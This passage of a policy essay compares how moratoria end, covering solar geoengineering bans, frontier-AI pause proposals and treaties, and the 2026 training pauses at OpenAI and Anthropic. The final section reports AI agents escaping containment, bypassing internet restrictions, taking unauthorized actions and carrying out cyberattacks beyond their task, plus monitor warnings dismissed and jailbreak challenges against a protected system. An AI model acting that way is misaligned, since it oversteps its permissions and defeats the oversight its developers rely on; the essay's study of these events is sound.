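Supporters of non-use respond that a restriction on something that can't be governed fairly doesn't need a condition for lifting it. Solar geoengineering would affect every country, but only a few would be able to run it. Mulugetta and colleagues point out that its promoters are largely US-based interests and institutions funded by technology billionaires, and that African countries could expect little or no say. Termination shock makes this worse, because a country that disliked the results could not safely demand an immediate stop. Supporters also fear that merely taking the idea seriously gives the fossil-fuel industry a reason to delay. On this view, a condition such as "adequate governance" would be misleading, because it would suggest that approval would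 eventually come.

Many governments in the global South share this conclusion. In February 2024, African countries, with support from Mexico, Colombia, Fiji and Vanuatu, helped defeat a Swiss resolution at the UN Environment Assembly that called for more research into the benefits and risks of solar geoengineering. In July 2025, African environment ministers called for a global non-use agreement. In a statement republished by Ciel Voilé as *Les ministres africains appellent à un accord de non-utilisation de la géo-ingénierie* (2025), Aarti Gupta, one of the initiative's founders, counts nearly sixty Southern countries that want such an agreement or something similar.

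The fairness objection is serious, but it rests partly on a prediction about institutions that could be wrong. If the problem is that African countries would have no say, a system that gave them a real say, perhaps a veto, would solve it, and supporters of the restrictions could make that the condition for lifting them. They would lose little by doing so if they are right that no such system will ever exist. They might reasonably fear that other governments would soon claim to have met the condition with something much weaker. "Adequate governance" can be read loosely enough to allow this, but that is a better reason for a demanding condition with a named judge than for no condition. Opponents who think it wrong to manage the planet's sunlight under any government have no condition to offer and should call the proposal a ban.

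### Why a negotiated moratorium is hard to unwind

Some people who oppose deploying solar geoengineering now also oppose a formal moratorium on deployment. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* sets out their case. Governments would negotiate with different aims. Some would want to prevent deployment for good, others to wait for proper rules, and others to calm the public so that research could go ahead. The first group would make the moratorium as hard to lift as possible, while the last would want a light restriction, such as one with a short fixed term.

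Ending the moratorium would require agreement from many of the same governments. The biodiversity convention has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), and its governing body meets only every two years. ETC Group's *CBD needs to reinforce precaution against geoengineering to protect biodiversity* (2023) describes the convention's decisions on geoengineering as consensus decisions. According to ETC Group, Saudi Arabia alone forced the removal in 2024 of a paragraph the group had campaigned for, which expressed deep concern about uncontrolled field experiments. If so, a single government could also block a decision to relax the guidance.

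Several kinds of government would gain from refusing to lift the moratorium. Those that oppose the technology would get the ban they wanted, and those that fear a changed monsoon would avoid that risk. Governments that otherwise have little power over the climate could trade their votes, which richer countries would need, for money or a share of control. These are respectable reasons, but they mean that agreement on the science would not be enough to end the moratorium.

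People also tend to remember moratoria as stricter than they were. Just Security gives the example of commercial whaling. Governments voted in 1982 to pause it until they had assessed whale stocks, and it has since become subject to a de facto ban. The same is happening to the biodiversity guidance. In November 2026 the HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that opposes geoengineering, urged governments to uphold the "de facto moratorium on all climate geoengineering approaches". When Cook-Deegan used "de facto moratorium" for American IVF research, federal funding had actually stopped. The biodiversity guidance is not binding and exempts small studies.

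The governments most likely to deploy recklessly might never join a moratorium. A government that wanted to keep the option of deploying would demand weak terms, stay out, or break its promise. Strong terms would mostly bind governments that had no intention of deploying anyway. The United States, for example, has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. A moratorium might still make an outsider hesitate by increasing diplomatic opposition to deployment, but it would restrain cautious research programmes more reliably than reckless ones.

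Just Security argues that governments, funders and scientists should instead state individually that deployment is premature. They could do so immediately, and any of them could withdraw the statement without the consent of 195 others. The proposal deliberately doesn't specify when deployment would stop being premature, on the ground that it is too early to say. It is therefore also open-ended and could likewise become a prohibition, though no single holdout could keep it in force.

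### Would a moratorium reassure people?

Supporters of a limited moratorium reply that it could help research, because the public might be less suspicious of a small experiment if they knew that nobody was allowed to deploy the technology. SRM360 makes this argument and cites recombinant DNA research, where decades of useful work followed a carefully limited pause.

Herzog and Parson found in 2016 that research funders, under pressure from both sides, had avoided major commitments. A few small experiments had gone ahead anyway, through some mix of private or unrestricted money, unclear regulation and concealed intentions. Scientists learned little from these experiments, which mostly aroused opposition. A public rule separating permitted experiments from prohibited ones would probably have produced at least as much trust.

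But the 2010 guidance already draws roughly this line, and there is little sign that it reassured anyone. Horton thinks its effects have been mainly political and that it has prompted some groups to push for tighter restrictions. The guidance is not a fair test of a binding moratorium, because governments have not put it into practice and people therefore have no reason to feel protected by it. The defeat of the Swiss resolution in 2024 is more discouraging for supporters of research, because that resolution concerned research and would not have permitted deployment. Governments that think the research itself is dangerous will not accept it just because deployment is ruled out.

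A moratorium could also discourage research or push some of it out of public view. People may take the word as a judgement that the technology is bad, and so be less willing to study it. Even starting negotiations could delay research if funders decided they should wait for the result. I expect a moratorium would reassure people who mainly fear sudden deployment, but nobody has shown that they are the ones holding research back.

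### Waiting for evidence that the moratorium prevents

Suppose governments agree to stop all work on solar geoengineering until scientists understand its effects. Understanding them takes research, which the moratorium prohibits. Ten years later, scientists know little more than when they started, so the condition is still unmet and the moratorium continues. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because an opponent can truthfully say each year that the science is inadequate.

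The 2010 guidance, at least as written, avoids this circularity by exempting small studies. The Non-Use Agreement is not strictly circular either, because it does not formally make lifting the restrictions depend on new evidence. But a government reconsidering the agreement would surely ask what scientists had learned since it signed, and the agreement would have stopped much of that research. The warnings about the Indian monsoon and the Sahel come from climate models, so less modelling would also leave opponents with less evidence.

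A moratorium can obstruct the rule-making needed to lift it, just as it can obstruct the science. If governments may not lift a moratorium until there is a fair international system of control, somebody has to design that system, which means discussing in detail how governments might use the technology. The Non-Use Agreement would discourage international bodies from having that discussion, while the biodiversity guidance permits it but does not require it. ETC Group told delegates at the 2024 meeting that none of the guidance's conditions had been met. This was plainly true of global controls, and it could remain true for decades.

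A moratorium could stop only deployment and large experiments, while allowing models, laboratory work and small outdoor tests. This would avoid blocking the research needed to decide whether to lift it, but such a moratorium needs a definition of "small". Just Security suggests that researchers could promise not to release more than a set quantity of material, run irreversible experiments, or exceed a set level of radiative forcing (the change in the balance between energy reaching the Earth and energy leaving it). The Overshoot Commission would instead prohibit anything that risks significant harm across borders. That rule addresses the concern about harm more directly, but a limit on quantity is much easier to check.

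Even a generous exemption can't supply all the evidence. Suppose natural variation moves the world's average temperature by about 0.1°C from year to year, each year independently, and scientists otherwise know exactly what the temperature would have been. Averaged over n years, the uncertainty is 0.1/√n degrees. To be fairly confident of a cooling, scientists might want it to be twice that uncertainty:

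n = (0.2 / cooling)²

Researchers could detect global cooling of 0.2°C in a year, but an experiment that large would be close to deployment. Detecting 0.05°C of cooling would take 16 years, and detecting 0.01°C would take 400. Satellites could detect the extra reflected sunlight sooner, but many countries worry most about regional rainfall, and changes in it would be harder to detect because it varies far more than global temperature.

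"Adequate science" has to mean evidence that models, past volcanic eruptions and small tests can provide. If it means direct proof of how deployment would affect the monsoon, even a moratorium that allows small experiments becomes circular, because only deployment could provide that proof. Heritable genome editing has a similar problem with long-term safety. A graded approach like Asilomar's would help, with larger experiments allowed only if the results of smaller ones justified them. At the last step, governments would still have to accept some risk that no earlier experiment could rule out.

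### Where things stood in November 2026

The parties to the biodiversity convention met again in Yerevan, Armenia, and finished on 31 October 2026. They adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on marine and coastal biodiversity, according to CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). There is no sign that they lifted the 2010 guidance or made anyone responsible for deciding when its conditions are met. They will next meet in Quito in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

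No country had adopted the Non-Use Agreement when Horton wrote in 2025, and the European Commission was still considering its advisers' two proposals. Mexico announced in 2022 that it intended to ban solar geoengineering, but Horton could not determine whether it had done so.

The United States is moving towards outright bans. According to SRM360, politicians proposed bans in 37 states and at the federal level between 2023 and 27 July 2026. Many of the state bills draw on the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals. Tennessee has banned outdoor solar geoengineering work. The ban has had little practical effect, because the spraying its sponsors wanted to stop was not happening, but it prohibits even small outdoor experiments.

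## Proposed limits on frontier AI and how they would end

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Several large companies are competing to train the next frontier model, and the United States and China are competing as well. People who want to stop or slow this work have proposed limits that last for a fixed term, limits that end when certain conditions are met, and a treaty of unlimited duration. By early December 2026, no government had adopted any of these proposals.

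### Six months, starting in March 2023

The best-known proposal came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

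The signatories said laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

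The words "at least" set only a minimum, as in the 2025 order on gain-of-function research. The signatories did not say whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished, who would judge the protocols, or how long a government moratorium would last. Six months was also very little time to prove the safety of systems that the signatories believed even the creators could not understand or reliably control.

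The scope of the proposed pause was also loosely defined. The letter covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, described a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. These criteria differ because a smaller model trained with better methods can be more powerful than a larger one.

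The laboratories did not pause, so the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted the letter's six months from the day of publication and marked its expiry in September 2023. FLI's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that companies would not say when or how a slowdown might happen. FLI could point to congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed and that no major company had agreed to disclose its training data.

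The signatories cited human germline modification and gain-of-function research as examples of technologies that society had paused, but the US funding pause on gain-of-function research had ended more than five years earlier.

### Superintelligence, until two conditions hold

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, this time with conditions for ending the ban instead of a fixed time limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The newsletter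 calls the proposal a moratorium, which is a better word than "prohibition" because the statement allows for an end.

The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even if scientists and the public were both persuaded, the prohibition would continue until somebody lifted it, and the statement does not specify who could. The scientific condition also requires scientists to agree on a prediction about a future project, which is harder than agreeing on a finding about an existing system.

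Public support is easier to measure, at least while it is clearly missing. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in FLI's polling agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo. If opinion later moved, governments would face the same problem as with a "broad societal consensus" on gene editing. They would also have to decide whether one country's public could approve a system that might endanger every other country.

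### A treaty of unlimited duration

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their proposed coalition would start with the United States and China and try to bring in every other country.

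The treaty's main tool is a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Some existing models already exceed the higher limit. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could not train new models on that scale. To make cheating harder, the treaty would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

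A compute limit loosens by itself if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After t years, a run at the limit would therefore achieve what today takes

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP.

After five years, that comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 243 times the original limit, even though no one voted to relax it. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient algorithms and chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

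The proposed halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend; expert agreement that the methods work for superintelligence; strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology; and development by a globally monitored project. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

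These conditions appear in the explanation of the plan, but the draft's article on duration says only that the agreement is "of unlimited duration". A review conference would meet every three years to check that the treaty was achieving its purposes, which is different from checking whether it was still needed.

An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would have to approve any amendment unanimously. A technical body could adjust the compute limit without an amendment, but either country could veto the change. In an emergency, the treaty's head official could also change the limit alone, but that change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The halt itself would continue unless both governments agreed to relax it. Scher and colleagues chose this design so that short-term pressure could not weaken the limits.

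A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, but leaving would give it no way to resume the restricted work. Before withdrawing, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

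### Slowing down without a stop

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the software developer Simon Willison quotes it. Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) reports that senior executives were among them.

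The AI lab employees wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. Since the request would not stop any work, it needed no end condition, but governments would eventually have to decide when to start slowing development and when to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the employees turned to Washington because no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

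Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September when he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had not signed the 2023 letter because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

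Amodei believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The extra time is what he hoped a slowdown would achieve. It could not serve as a fixed term, because measuring it would require knowing when models would have reached those levels without the slowdown.

His plan works more like a release condition for each model. Companies would keep training but take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and outside evaluators embedded in the companies would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with other countries. The plan depends heavily on what counts as adequate. But as at Asilomar, decisions would apply to particular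 pieces of work, so one unresolved question would not have to delay the whole field.

Several rivals backed Amodei, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, but governments were less receptive. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

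*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that AI's benefits are great, that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the judgement to the company.

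Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, while negotiators sought a slowdown lasting many years. Scher and colleagues' treaty is one of the deals he has in mind. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

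Lifland's proposal is close to what Herzog and Parson call a bargaining moratorium, which should end with an agreement. Lifland also says what should happen if there is no agreement, which the FLI letter and statement do not address. But somebody would have to decide that China was determined to race, and American companies eager to resume would want to reach that conclusion early.

### Why some people want no end date

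Supporters of an open end argue that nobody can yet describe what proof of safety would look like. A model's behaviour comes from training, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Scher and colleagues point out that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Berg and his colleagues could measure whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but there is no similar test for whether a system far more intelligent than its testers would stay under control, and a test written now might measure the wrong thing.

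A fixed end date would arrive whether or not researchers had solved the alignment problem. Companies would have waited years for it, and a government that had promised them an end would find it awkward to extend the halt. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough. They would rather have an agreement that permits a long halt, because leaders could still shorten it, whereas nobody could undo an uncontrolled superintelligence. Some hope that AI could solve the alignment problem much faster, but Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do so and that more capable ones might already be dangerous.

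The last part of this case depends on leaders ending the halt once it is safe to do so. In American embryo research, a restriction continued long after an expert board had found some of the suspended work acceptable, and a single veto could prolong the AI halt in the same way. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even if he is only partly right, many people would die during an unnecessary decade of waiting. Uncertainty about safety is a good reason not to set a date, but it does not justify leaving the conditions out of the treaty. The treaty could require the three-yearly conference to report on each condition and explain what was still missing.

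Others think that people should never build some kinds of AI. Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their makers. If that is right, better safety research might never be enough, because a more reliable machine would still end up in charge. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that this position implies an agreement with no condition for relaxing it. Someone who favors such a ban could still sign the 2025 statement, expecting that the scientists would never agree, and so could someone who expected them to agree within ten years.

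Finke prefers a limit on computing power to a ban on specific dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself and spread without human help. He warns that there is no reliable way to specify a level of capability when companies have reasons to get around the definition. Countries would also disagree about which abilities were too valuable to give up. Inspectors can check computing power more easily, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. A limit on it therefore needs a way to end, whereas a precisely defined ban on dangerous capabilities would not need to be relaxed, because it would leave other AI alone.

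### What treaty law does with silence

Finke distinguishes between relaxing an agreement and terminating it. Raising a compute limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would relax the agreement, while raising the limit so high that it no longer restricted anyone would amount to termination. He expects the limit to rise in gradual steps, so governments would not have to decide all at once that frontier AI was safe, and they could stop after one step if the results were worrying.

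Past treaties offer little guidance on when to take those steps. Finke examined nine arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none states criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and the treaty over. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice because of "extraordinary events". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships for at least about 14 years, after which any one country could end it for everyone by giving notice, as Japan did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

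This absence is understandable because most of these treaties pursue goals that are never finished, such as keeping biological weapons out of arsenals. A compute limit is supposed to become unnecessary, so its drafters have to include a clause for ending it, which the earlier treaties did not need.

If a treaty does not say how it ends, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. A treaty can end at any time if all its parties consent. A country cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A country can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for joining, and the change radically transforms what the country still has to do.

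Finke thinks a country could probably use that last route if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But he, Scher and many others have already written about this danger, and governments negotiating an AI treaty would surely discuss it. They would then struggle to claim that they had not foreseen it. So if a treaty doesn't say when its limits end, in practice they continue until everyone agrees to lift them.

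### Seven ways to relax a compute limit

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- Accuracy is whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to meet it on paper and opponents try to keep it unmet.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition holds.
- Sovereignty is whether a country keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
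- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He ranks sovereignty high partly because he assumes the signatories could not physically stop one another from training AI. A country that felt trapped might cheat and accept the damage to its reputation.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
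|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |

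The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Finke's table gives having no end condition a medium grade for precedent, but his text calls it low. His medium grade for the accuracy of an incident-free period looks generous. He calls such a period only weak evidence of safety, because it would show how existing models behave under the limits but reveal little about more powerful models without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

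The global project would replace competing companies with a single effort that could spend more time on safety. Agreeing to create it might be harder than agreeing on the limits, and any country whose membership was essential could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, is the only condition graded high for accuracy. The signatories could appoint a council of experts and ask it how likely unrestricted AI would be to cause a catastrophe over, say, 25 years. But governments might refuse to be bound by its answer if they disagreed with the council about which dangers mattered most or how much risk to accept.

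Narrower technical tests would leave less room for argument, but a system can pass one and still be unsafe. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Many got harmful answers to some of the ten test questions, but none got them to all ten. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. A treaty that required only the first result would have relaxed its limits shortly before the protection failed. Finke does not recommend any of the technical tests he describes as a release condition, which supports the claim that nobody can yet write a good one.

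### Five years to write the conditions

Finke's solution is to postpone writing the conditions for relaxing the limits. He borrows the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed on binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, he would restrict training from the start and postpone only the conditions.

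The agreement would have a first term of five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would move into its next phase and the organisation would judge when they had been met. If the parties did not accept them, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Any country could withdraw at any time on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

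This is the most complete end condition in any of the AI proposals. It specifies a term, a body with an assigned task, and a procedure for handling disagreement.

Agreement would still be hard to reach. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO, 33 countries in all, would sign. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept is only about 18%. If the United States and China decided alone, it would be about 90%. Finke suggests letting a smaller group decide if unanimity looks unlikely, but given these odds, a smaller group should probably be the main plan.

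If the parties never agreed on conditions, the limits would eventually lapse. The two-year extension also needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse to extend. Finke does not say whether the parties could extend more than once. If they could not, the limits would lapse after seven years at the latest, even if nobody had shown that AI was any safer. Scher and colleagues' treaty has the opposite weakness, because a government that wanted permanent limits could keep them by doing nothing.

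One possible compromise is to relax the compute limit if talks fail, instead of ending it. The limit could rise by a fixed step, perhaps threefold, and stay there until the next deadline. By stalling, a country that wanted no limits would gain only one increase, which a country that wanted permanent limits would have to accept if it stalled. The increase might still be dangerous, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, but it would be much less risky than removing the limit.

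Agreed conditions might also never be met. The limits would then last indefinitely, and a country that had lost patience could escape them only by withdrawing. Finke chose four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and give up its chips.

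Finke's shorter notice makes joining easier but weakens the agreement. Each country would judge for itself whether events were extraordinary. Others might dispute that judgment, as many still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in Finke's scenario they could not stop the country from training. A government willing to accept the damage to its reputation would therefore be promising only four months of restraint at a time. If the United States or China left, the other would probably follow.

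### Preparing for the expiry date

A known end date helps a virus laboratory plan, but it could also let an AI company build data centres, collect training data and design its next model in time to start training the day the limit expired. Finke recognises that this would make a fixed term a less accurate measure of danger, since the risk could jump just as the protection ended. The date would also give companies an obvious time to lobby against renewal.

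Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If a five-year limit held training runs at their initial size while companies kept expanding their data centres fast enough to support fourfold annual growth, they could begin a run roughly 1,000 (4⁵) times larger than the limit the day after it expired. Finke's limit would not restrict research on algorithms, so each operation would also achieve more than it had five years earlier.

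Without a limit, companies might have reached the same scale at about the same time, but they would have trained many models of intermediate size on the way. Researchers could have studied each one and perhaps noticed a danger early. A sudden jump in scale after a limit ends would remove that opportunity.

Companies would probably expand a little more slowly, because they could not use the extra chips for large training runs in the meantime. But they could still earn money by running existing models on those chips, so even a company that thought renewal fairly likely might keep building. Doubt about renewal would most discourage spending on things useful only for a larger training run.

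Companies would prepare for a release condition too, but that preparation could be useful. If the limit rose only after someone had solved a particular safety problem, a company in a hurry would have to fund work on that problem. It might also look for an easy way to pass the test without making its models safer, which is why Finke stresses accuracy under pressure.

The agreement might also have to restrict preparations to prevent a rush at the end of a fixed term. Finke accepts that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. Besides checking training runs, inspectors would have to judge whether a new data centre was meant to serve current customers or to train a much larger model as soon as the limit expired.

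## The pauses at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended parts of their own work in 2026, mainly because their models had reached computer systems they should not have. No government required the suspensions, and most ended within days or weeks.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an early pause. A few staff had been using a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

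That month's security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to much wider pauses. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately and let some resume under tighter controls.

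OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) OpenAI announced the pause only after it had ended, so the public never had an end condition to hold the company to.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and for this one the company did state a condition. It would first do smaller runs and tests to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It set no date and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

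OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after that announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to having new safety and security requirements in place. That is not quite the condition it had announced, because a company can make a training environment more secure without learning anything new about how the model behaves. OpenAI did publish encouraging results for Astra, its newest model at the time. In simulations designed to tempt a model into attacking the systems around it, Astra never tried to, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests. But the paused run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI gave no score that those versions had to reach. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

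### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed its pauses on 31 August, after most of them had ended, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own tests. Both had since resumed, the outside tests under a new list of safety practices.

Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where a model attempts its training tasks, for several weeks while it built an automated monitor for them. Most reinforcement learning was running again by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that some high-risk work had not resumed. Anthropic said that some environments would stay paused until someone had reviewed them by hand, and others until an updated monitor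 was ready.

These conditions are much more definite than "more evidence of alignment", since staff can easily tell whether anyone has reviewed an environment, though they will find it harder to tell whether the review was any good. Anthropic admitted that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

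Anthropic had taken stricter measures before the incidents became known. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each repaired one had to pass a new certification before being used in another training run. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic's account doesn't list the criteria, so readers can't judge how strict they were.

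### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again after another incident in September. It stopped the affected training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It gave no end date, but said the pause would last until "we have both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

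OpenAI had promised more red-teaming but had not promised to stay paused until the attacks failed, and many of them succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. The company added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

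OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought training of its most capable models was still paused.

Reports differ on when the incident happened. Most give 20 September, which is almost certainly right, while a syndicated story on NDTV gives 2 September, probably because someone left out a zero. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) takes the later date from OpenAI's incident report. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) wrote on Saturday 26 September that the incident had happened "just last weekend", and 2 September was a Wednesday. OpenAI also counted 11 days from the start of the pause to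 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September. That count seems to begin with the pause of the affected run, so the wider pause, which OpenAI decided on afterwards, was probably a little shorter.

OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those improvements would be. The restriction is as open-ended as anything in the solar geoengineering proposals, but it should do less harm, because OpenAI says its models don't need the live internet for training.

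By November, OpenAI was presenting pauses as a normal part of its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back.

| Work suspended | End condition announced | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | None before it ended | Two weeks |
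| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Safeguards checked and more evidence of alignment | More than two weeks, ending 28 August |
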